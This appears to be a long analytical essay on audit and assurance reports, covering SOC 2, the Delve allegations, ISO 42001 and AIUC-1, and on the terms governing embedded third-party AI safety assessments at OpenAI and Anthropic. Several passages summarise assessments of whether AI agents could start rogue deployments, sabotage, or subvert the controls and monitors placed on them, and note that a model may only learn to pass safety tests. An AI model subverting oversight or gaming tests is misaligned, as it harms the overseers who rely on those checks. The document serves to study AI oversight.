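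AICPA's *SOC 2® Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2023) says that companies may distribute SOC 3 reports freely because the reports lack detail. Readers cannot misinterpret tests that the report leaves out, but they can easily and wrongly assume that a clean opinion means the auditor found no problems. When the AICPA introduced SOC 3, the Journal of Accountancy acknowledged that the report would often be too brief for users' needs.

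A badge on a website contains even less information. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, objects to "SOC certification" badges in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026). She says a SOC 2 is an examination, not a certification, and a badge wrongly implies that every company has had the same work done. A plain "SOC 2" badge does not show whether the report is a Type 1 or a Type 2, or whether it has no exceptions or 30.

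The missing detail affects what a buyer can do. A retailer that reads Larkspur's SOC 2 report could ask for the late reviews, or add a contract term requiring Larkspur to confirm each quarter that it has done them. A retailer that sees only the SOC 3 report has no reason to ask for either.

### How buyers rely on too much

Even the full report can mislead a buyer who reads only the opinion, because some of the controls it relies on are the customer's job. For example, Larkspur might expect each retailer to remove its own former employees from the refunds dashboard. If a retailer doesn't, someone it dismissed could approve refunds to their own bank card, and the auditor's opinion about Larkspur would still be correct. Open Exam Prep's *Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls* teaches accountants to treat a customer control that isn't in place as a gap that the customer's own auditor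 has to address.

A SOC 2 report often has another gap, because the company may "carve out" its suppliers' controls instead of including them. METR's report carves out Amazon Web Services, which hosts its platform. Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon's controls, and its opinion depends on Amazon having applied the ones METR assumed in its design. METR says it reviews Amazon's assurance reports at least once a year. An AI developer that sends METR confidential data has to trust that review or read Amazon's reports itself.

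For an AI product, a carve-out could remove the part that matters most. If Larkspur rents its model from a larger developer, its SOC 2 might cover Larkspur's servers and leave out the company that receives every shopper's message. Public reports do not have to work this way. The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity report, which anyone may normally read, requires managers to take responsibility for all the controls in their company's security programme, including those that a supplier operates. (It does not include the auditor's test results either.)

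The report also becomes less current over time. Insight Assurance signed its opinion on METR in December 2025, four and a half months after the date the opinion covers. Deloitte (2025) suggests that customers seek evidence from closer to the date that matters to them, or ask the provider to have its auditor do more tests.

### Who checks the auditors

A customer can judge whether three missing reviews are serious only if someone actually looked for them. US accounting firms check each other's work through peer review, in which an outside accountant examines a selection of a firm's files.

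The growth of SOC 2 has strained this system. Dozens of software companies now help clients prepare for the examination, and some refer them to accounting firms. The software can save time by collecting evidence directly from the client's systems, but Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reports that some companies promise results within weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien of the assessment firm Schellman said there that any five reports from such a source can be identical except for the client's logo. His firm competes with the cheaper providers, so he has an interest in criticising them, but the AICPA soon raised similar concerns. It warned accountants in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) about contracts that let a software company influence the scope, the timing or the auditor's access to evidence.

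In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers how to spot copied work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) explains that reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. Reviewers often can't notice this from one file, so those who see warning signs may need to compare several, often about five. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of reviews at firms with SOC 2 clients, starting in June.

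Peer review still misses some firms. Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, from a security company, notes that a new accounting firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work. Pawlicki adds that some people signing reports may not have enrolled in peer review or even have a licence.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a US start-up, founded in 2023, that sells compliance software. In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its customers to say that Delve had exposed their draft reports through a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of those customers published an analysis of the files. According to that analysis, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and accounting firms approved them without real testing.

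The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which contained a stock sentence about scanning devices. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the same four controls were untested, supposedly because nothing had happened to trigger them. For example, the auditor concluded every time that the client had made no significant changes to its staff or their roles. All 259 also omitted the same word from a sentence about security incidents. Some drafts contained test results and a final opinion before the customer had supplied a description of its company.

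The finding about staff changes is very hard to explain as coincidence. Suppose each company had a 95% chance of having no significant staff change during the period, which is a high estimate for start-ups. If the companies were independent, the chance that all 259 had none would be about one in 600,000.

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied faking reports or evidence. It said that it gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It also argued that similar wording is normal because companies adopt standard controls, and that its ready-made board minutes and policies were only templates for customers to adapt.

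Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, halted automation that interacted with audits, and offered customers free repeat audits. But Kaushik attributed the leak to a targeted cyberattack and called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selective screenshots and data taken out of context. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, a move that one of the founders described as "parting ways".

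The leaked files are good evidence that somebody filled in test results before the tests. Standard controls can explain why two companies have the same password policy, but not why an auditor reached the same conclusion about their staff. The files are weaker evidence about the finished reports, since Delve described them as drafts and an auditor could in principle have replaced the results before signing. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether that happened. The AICPA could do some of this. In a notice in *System and Organization Controls*, it confirms that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, but does not name the vendor or give an outcome.

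A cyberattack, if there was one, would not make the files false. The anonymous author also admits adopting inaccurate policies and keeping quiet when Delve's software gave a potential customer false answers based on them. That makes the account of how customers behaved more believable, but it also gives the author a reason to blame Delve.

### Whether confidentiality delayed the discovery

Restricting who could see Delve's reports probably delayed the discovery that they shared a template, although nobody can say by how long. Each customer normally saw only its own report, which looked ordinary by itself. After the first accusations, Delve claimed that "no two audit reports are the same", and outsiders could test that claim only because the files had leaked. Even then, different logos and company names shifted the text around the page, so it took a computer search of all the files to show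 how similar they were.

But many people were allowed to read these reports, so confidentiality does not explain why they missed the problem. The author found that quite a few large buyers never opened the report or only wanted it to meet a formal requirement. Stricter buyers asked to see the penetration test and the risk assessment, and the author's company could not answer them honestly. Those buyers found the weakness in one supplier by following up on a restricted report, but they had no way of knowing that hundreds of other suppliers might have the same one.

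Publishing a SOC 3 for every customer would not have exposed the copying, because a SOC 3 leaves out the test results that were identical. Publishing every SOC 2 would have exposed it quickly, but would also have given attackers network diagrams and lists of weaknesses. A better option is for one trusted body to receive all the reports in confidence and search them for repeated text. Peer reviewers already do something similar with about five reports at a time, but so small a sample may miss the copying if a firm with thousands of clients uses different templates for different industries, and firms outside peer review are not sampled at all. A central collection would expose the copying in both cases, if somebody checked that the reports in it matched the ones customers receive.

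### AI reports built on the same model

SOC 2 can show that a company protects its customers' data, but it was not designed to show that an AI model gives correct answers. Accountants have begun to sell agreed-upon procedures reports to fill this gap. In *AI Accuracy*, the accounting firm Sensiba offers to recalculate a model's accuracy on a sample of cases, inspect records of its training and examine the developer's tests for bias.

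Since such a report contains no opinion, its value depends on which tests the client chose. Suppose the accountant takes 500 of Larkspur's test messages and confirms that the agent handled 94% of them correctly, as Larkspur claimed. This verifies Larkspur's count, but not that the messages resemble the ones a particular retailer receives, or that Larkspur labelled the right answers correctly. Sensiba advertises "independent validation", which a buyer could easily take for a judgement that the model is good enough. The buyer needs the list of procedures to see that the accountant made no such judgement.

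An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate resembles a SOC 3 even more closely. The certifier checks the company's policies, risk assessments and division of responsibilities. It then gives the company an audit report that records any "nonconformities", meaning places where the company did not meet the standard. The public normally sees only a certificate with the company's name, the scope of the certification and its dates. Under the general rules for certifiers, the company has to correct a major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but the certifier can accept a plan to fix a minor one.

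If Larkspur had skipped the required impact assessment for 3 of 25 product changes, the certifier might class this as minor and issue the certificate. A retailer would be no more likely to find out than a reader of the SOC 3 was to learn about the missing access reviews. The retailer can ask Larkspur for the audit report and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls Larkspur uses and its reasons for leaving others out. But Larkspur can refuse, and the audit report, unlike a SOC 2 report, isn't written for customers.

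ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for certifiers, including their competence in AI and their impartiality. It may improve audits, but it doesn't require certifiers to publish what they find, and an impartial certifier can still rely on poor evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the agent, and who could have tampered with the evidence. The lowest of the three is the audit's overall grade. An audit by a separate company that the developer pays gets 2 on the first scale, but if it relies on logs the developer could have edited, it gets 1 for evidence and therefore 1 overall. The allegations against Delve involve the same weakness, since a separate auditor is of little use if someone else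 has already filled in the evidence.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard written for AI agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance against agents' failures. Certification combines a review of the applicant's controls with technical tests of the agent, which the applicant must repeat at least every quarter. The repeated testing suits products that change often. A certifier linked to an insurer has some reason to care whether the tests predict real losses, but it also earns money when more companies pass. A retailer considering a certified refunds agent should therefore ask for the test results, including how many attempts to extract a false refund succeeded and whether the approval limit was on at the time.

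## Agreeing publication and access terms with an AI developer

An AI assessor has to negotiate with the developer what a report will contain and who may read it, whereas an accountant writing a SOC 2 report can look these points up. An OpenAI spokesperson says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded assessments have no standards yet, although the AI Evaluator Forum has published one on the conditions under which evaluators work.

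The best time to negotiate these terms is before the work starts. At that point, neither side knows what the assessor will find, and the assessor can still turn the job down. After a bad finding, the developer knows what it would be letting the assessor publish.

### What the assessor may examine

An access clause should name the models, records and staff that the assessor may see, and say who picks the samples. Suppose Larkspur has 100,000 transcripts from its refunds agent and lets the assessor read 500. If the assessor draws them at random and finds no improper refunds, probably fewer than about 0.6% of all the transcripts contain one, but that could still be as many as 600. If Larkspur picks the 500, the assessor can conclude almost nothing about the other 99,500.

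Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one set of terms in detail. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation by its models. For six weeks from early December 2026, its staff may use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. They may also read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this does the developer little harm if it has good reasons for refusing, and it stops readers from mistaking a gap in the evidence for a finding of no problems.

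In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, says its own access is not comparable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether the company's models try to undermine the controls on them. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complains that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

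Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides could be right, since access can be deep and still cover very little. Limited coverage is a problem because the claims are broad. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists four claims that Apollo will assess, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Evidence about part of one model's training cannot support a claim about everything OpenAI's models have done inside the company. Apollo would have to narrow the claim or report that it could not assess it.

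### The developers' case for secrecy

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Its solution is to show the information to assessors and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Confidentiality gives assessors access to more information. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared evidence that it had not made public.

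Developers also have to worry about the assessor's own security, because one assessor may hold the secrets of several competitors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March and used it to run public AI models on METR's account. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. It still regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. It already sorted information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

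Cotra (2026) argues the opposite in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it. Cotra therefore objects to relying on judgements that outsiders cannot examine, because the field can't develop safety standards that way. Accountants do have settled methods, so readers of a financial audit have less need to see the auditor's working papers.

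Anthropic has strong reasons to keep the wording of an attack or the details of a training method secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold an overall conclusion. A competitor that reads "the developer's monitoring would miss many attempts at sabotage" learns nothing it could copy. The case for secrecy therefore supports a right to redact certain passages much more strongly than a right to approve the whole report.

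### Who approves publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces extracts from its contracts with outside testers. They allow a tester to publish research only if the use is non-commercial, the text reveals no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists several published after review. But the extracts do not limit its review to those two grounds. They also set no deadline for a response, so OpenAI could block a report by never replying.

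The definition of confidential information covers anything the tester produces with a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and it treats each version of a model separately. If a tester finds that an early version gives useful help with a weapon, and OpenAI releases a safer version a month later, the finding about the early version is still confidential. A finding about a model that OpenAI never releases because it is too dangerous also remains confidential.

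METR obtained better terms in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that did not need any company's approval. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

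The companies received a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

These terms did not become standard. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's post on a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets, but a communications team also protects the company's reputation, and protecting a reputation is a poor reason to change a safety finding.

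Anthropic also held a veto over a review of part of its Risk Report that METR published in October 2026. Anthropic did not use the veto, but readers cannot tell whether the possibility affected the wording. That month Anthropic gave six METR staff much deeper access on new terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

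In November OpenAI announced assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes common protocols for the assessments, including periods for publication and responsible disclosure.

| Engagement | Could the developer block the report? | What else limited it |
|---|---|---|
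| OpenAI's contract extracts, November 2025 | Yes, by refusing written approval | Results on unreleased models, and the contract terms themselves, are confidential |
| METR's pilot with four developers, February to March 2026 | No, but a developer could leave silently before approving any disclosure | Developers could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, OpenAI had to approve the post | A non-disclosure agreement |
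| METR's review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report, October 2026 | Yes, by veto | The possibility of a veto, which Anthropic did not use |
| METR's embedded work at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments, November 2026 | No | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

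### Grounds for redaction

A developer that gives up its veto over publication can still redact the substance of a report unless the contract limits the grounds for redaction. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rules out the worst abuse, but most damaging findings about a developer's internal systems are also confidential, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead.

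Transluce's terms let OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could ask to redact most of the evidence. The concern is realistic, since in METR's November 2026 assessment Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A narrower clause would list the harms that justify a redaction and require the developer to say which one applies.

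Transluce also agreed not to publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally. Readers will therefore learn more about the models they can already use than about the ones OpenAI's staff are working with now. METR's pilot was about such internal models, so a developer can allow some publication about them.

Two other terms partly make up for this restriction. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will also receive the complete report, so at least one reader of the withheld results will not work for the managers under assessment and can ask them difficult questions.

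### How long the terms last

A contract should specify when the duty of confidentiality ends. In one of OpenAI's contract extracts, the duty ends two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Under that term, an assessor that learned in December 2026 about a weakness in a developer's monitoring could not describe it until December 2028, by which time the developer would probably have replaced both the model and the monitor.

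The same extract allows the tester to make disclosures required by law or court order, provided it tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The extract has no exception for voluntary warnings. If an assessor found a danger that no law required it to disclose, it would have to rely on the developer to warn the people at risk. *Reeser* illustrates the risk of relying on the client, because the engineers in that case told a beryllium plant's owners about its emissions but did not tell the neighbours.

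### Silent exit

METR's pilot let any company withdraw, for any reason, before it approved the release of non-public information about itself. If a company had withdrawn, METR would not have told the public that it had taken part. A developer unsure about outside assessment might join only on these terms, and four large competitors did join.

The condition makes the published results harder to interpret. Suppose six developers join a pilot, two leave after seeing unfavorable drafts, and the assessor reports that all four participants had adequate monitoring. The report is accurate, but a reader would think that every developer examined had passed, when two of the six had not. There is no evidence that a company left METR's pilot this way, but there wouldn't be any if the company had left silently.

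An assessor can keep the option to withdraw but make any withdrawal visible by announcing the participants before the tests begin. Transluce and Apollo announced their work at OpenAI in advance and told readers to expect reports. If a report never appears, journalists can ask why. If a developer will not allow an announcement, the assessor could still publish how many companies started and how many finished.

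The assessor also needs the right to withdraw, for example if the developer cuts its access halfway through, and to say that it withdrew and why. Otherwise the developer can keep mentioning an assessment that the assessor no longer thinks is worth finishing.

### Payment and goodwill

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. Every contract should include that rule, but an assessor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the client.

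Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and lend it devices and office space. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic nonetheless supplies METR's team with equipment and workspace. This is sensible for security, but it means the team can't work without Anthropic's cooperation.

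Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can take back whatever authority METR has and because METR is not independent in the way the law requires of a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at the client would normally have a conflict of interest. Disclosure lets readers allow for the social ties, but it doesn't stop the developer from ending access at will. A fixed term of access, with a short list of reasons for ending it early, would be more useful for that.

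Business ties can also be awkward. Mowshowitz relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's protocols have rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods, which typically stop people from moving straight from one side to the other. A contract could apply similar rules to takeover talks.

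### What METR left out

METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit and smaller decisions during the pilot. It objected to a redaction only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

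The companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark every removal. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. It still stands by its claims and conclusions.

Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, as long as the author would also leave out an equally weak claim in the company's favour. A reader can't check that without seeing the drafts. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because an insurer that covers two of the four companies would want to know which one monitors its agents better. But a fair comparison needs similar evidence from each company, and a company that expects to come last in a public ranking may decline to take part next time.

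METR could make these admissions because its terms allowed them. Under OpenAI's 2025 extracts, the contract terms are confidential, so a tester would need permission to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the text. The right to disclose the terms is therefore worth negotiating for even if the other terms are bad. Apollo calls such disclosure "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to its pilot.

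### Talking to staff

Staff can tell an assessor about things the company's documents leave out, such as a test that a team dropped because the results looked bad. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". METR asks for private interviews because an engineer whose manager is in the room will probably repeat the official account.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Von Arx says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request a formal statement about something they learned informally.

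Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Larkspur's assessor that someone switched off the $50 approval limit for three weeks in August. Under a rule like Apollo's, the assessor could look for the change in the system's logs and publish it if it is there. Checking is good practice anyway, because the engineer might be wrong about the dates or have a grudge. But an assessor without access to the logs would have to ask Larkspur. If only three engineers are on the approved list and only one of them works on the approval limit, asking would reveal who talked. An engineer who foresaw this might say nothing. A confirmation rule therefore works well only when the assessor has broad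 access to records.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Staff will also be less forthcoming if they think they could lose their jobs for talking to an assessor. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and that OpenAI publicly defended its decision the next day.

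*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what they shared or which policies they broke. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job and he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

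The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for passing trade secrets to an outsider, even one it invited in, but it can also use a vague confidentiality policy to get rid of a critic. The messages and the exact policies would help to show which happened here, but neither side has published them.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. The researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They have an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he communicated with METR, but doesn't know what he did wrong, has good reason to avoid METR altogether. Under the approved list that OpenAI introduced the following month, some employees at least know that they may talk, but everyone else has to wait for permission.

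A contract can reduce this uncertainty by listing the subjects that staff may discuss with the assessor and requiring the developer to send the list to every employee. It can also forbid the developer from punishing anyone for discussing those subjects with the assessor. An employee usually cannot enforce a contract between two other parties, so the developer should make the same promise in its employment policies.

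### Sample terms for a public report

Suppose Larkspur wants a public report on its refunds agent as well as the restricted one for retailers. The assessor, which would still need a disclaimer for unknown readers, might propose these terms:

> The assessor may publish its report without Larkspur's approval, but will send Larkspur a draft 14 days beforehand. Within seven days, Larkspur may point out errors and require the assessor to redact any passage that would help someone attack the agent, reveal a trade secret or identify a customer. Larkspur must give a reason for each redaction and may not redact the overall conclusion. If a passage describes a flaw that Larkspur is still fixing, the assessor will withhold the passage for up to 60 days. The assessor may state how many redactions Larkspur required, on what grounds, and whether they affect the conclusion. Any Larkspur employee may speak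 to the assessor in private about the agent, and Larkspur will not try to find out who said what. If either side ends the work early, the assessor may say so and give its reasons. If Larkspur does not fix a serious danger in time, the assessor may warn the retailers that use the agent. The assessor may publish these terms.

The seven-day limit prevents Larkspur from blocking the report by ignoring it. The 60 days protect the retailers, because a description of the order-notes trick would be most useful to fraudsters before Larkspur had fixed it. Larkspur's lawyers would probably object most to the warning, since it lets an outsider decide what counts as a serious danger. The assessor could offer to consult an independent engineer first, as long as the engineer has to answer within days.

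Larkspur might well accept, because it needs the assessor's reputation to win customers. A leading AI developer needs any one assessor less, and can offer the work to another that asks for less. An assessor in a weak position may have to accept many redactions, or even a veto. It should still insist on the right to publish the terms, so that readers can give less weight to a report the developer could have blocked.

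## Writing the public version when evidence is withheld

The terms proposed to Larkspur give it seven days to read the assessor's draft and require redactions. The assessor should first write the report as though Larkspur would remove nothing. If the assessor leaves out an awkward detail because Larkspur will probably object to it, nobody records the omission and Larkspur never has to justify it.

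### From the full report to the public one

Suppose the full report also covers Larkspur's fraud monitoring. The assessor staged 50 frauds, and the monitoring caught 45. Larkspur marks four passages in the draft and gives a reason for each, and the assessor enters them in a log:

| Passage | Larkspur's reason | What the public version contains |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording of two messages that tricked the agent | It would help an attacker | The number of messages that worked, out of 600 |
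| The name of a retailer whose transcripts the assessor read | It identifies a customer | "A clothing retailer" |
| A description of the five frauds that the monitoring missed, all of which split one refund across several cards | It would help an attacker | "The monitoring caught 45 of 50 staged frauds" |
| Logs showing that someone switched off the $50 approval limit for three weeks in August | It is a trade secret | The original passage, because the assessor refused the request |

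Writing down the reasons for a cut makes them easier to challenge. A thief could use the description of the missed frauds, but a competitor learns no technique from the fact that a limit was off in August, so the assessor can keep that passage. The assessor could not have kept it if the contract had let Larkspur remove any non-public information. The public version should mark each cut and give the reason, so that readers don't think the assessor ignored the topic.

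Next, the assessor checks whether its conclusions still follow from the evidence left in the public version. The person who wrote the full report is badly placed to do this because they know what was withheld. It is better to give the public version to a colleague who has not seen the withheld evidence and ask what they would conclude from it.

The colleague would reach the same view of the agent without the exact messages or the retailer's name. On the monitoring, they would probably conclude that it catches about nine frauds in ten. The assessor knows that it may miss every fraud that splits a refund, and that a thief who discovers this can do it again and again. The public version is therefore misleading, although every sentence in it is true. The assessor could add:

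> The five frauds that the monitoring missed shared a feature that we cannot describe. Someone who discovered it could probably avoid the monitoring repeatedly, so the figure of 45 out of 50 makes the monitoring look stronger than it is.

This warning tells thieves that there is something to find. To give itself time to fix the flaw, Larkspur could ask the assessor to hold the passage back for up to 60 days. If Larkspur could somehow remove even this warning, the assessor should also take out the figure of 45, or decline to publish any conclusion about the monitoring.

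METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Based only on the evidence in the report, it would likely have disagreed. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published one review of the version it had received and another that anticipated the changes, and recommended that people read the first. Without the first review, readers would have seen only a corrected report and a milder review.

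### The redaction summary statement

A redaction summary statement tells readers what the developer could remove, whether it removed anything, and whether that matters to the conclusions. It should come near the beginning, before readers have formed a view. For Larkspur it might be:

> Larkspur could require us to remove passages that would help an attacker, reveal a trade secret or identify a customer. It could not block this report or change our conclusions. It required us to remove three passages, two because they would help an attacker and one because it would identify a customer. Removing two of the three does not affect our conclusions. The other describes the frauds that Larkspur's monitoring missed, and without it the monitoring looks stronger than we believe it is.

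The last sentence is the most useful because it gives the direction of the error. If it said only "One redaction was important to our conclusions", it would still be accurate, but readers would not know whether to think better or worse of Larkspur.

METR discloses more in some statements than in others. For the early 2026 pilot with four developers, METR wrote that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions "except where explicitly noted". That sentence covers all four companies and does not give the number of less important passages each one removed.

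A list of the categories of withheld material is more informative and usually harmless. After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato gave such a list in an online comment. The redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. The list is three lines long, and it seems it could have gone in the report itself.

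These statements deal with passages that a developer cuts from the assessor's text. A developer can also write its own summary, in which case there is nothing to redact. Larkspur could summarise the full report as "the agent rejected 598 of 600 attacks" and leave out the monitoring altogether. To deal with this, Brundage and colleagues propose that the assessor attest that a published summary is fair. The attestation could be short:

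> We have compared Larkspur's summary of 14 January 2027 with our full report. In our opinion it is a fair account of our conclusions, including the unfavourable ones.

An assessor who signs an attestation to the developer's public version should charge for the work and limit its liability, because signing makes it partly responsible for the developer's wording. The attestation protects readers who trust the assessor but doubt the developer. It does little for readers who doubt the assessor, since they still can't see the evidence.

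### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Redactions removed most of the important evidence from the public version, so it mainly gives METR's judgement, with part of the support for it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

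Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

Part of the support is public. Anthropic keeps its own version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including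 models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

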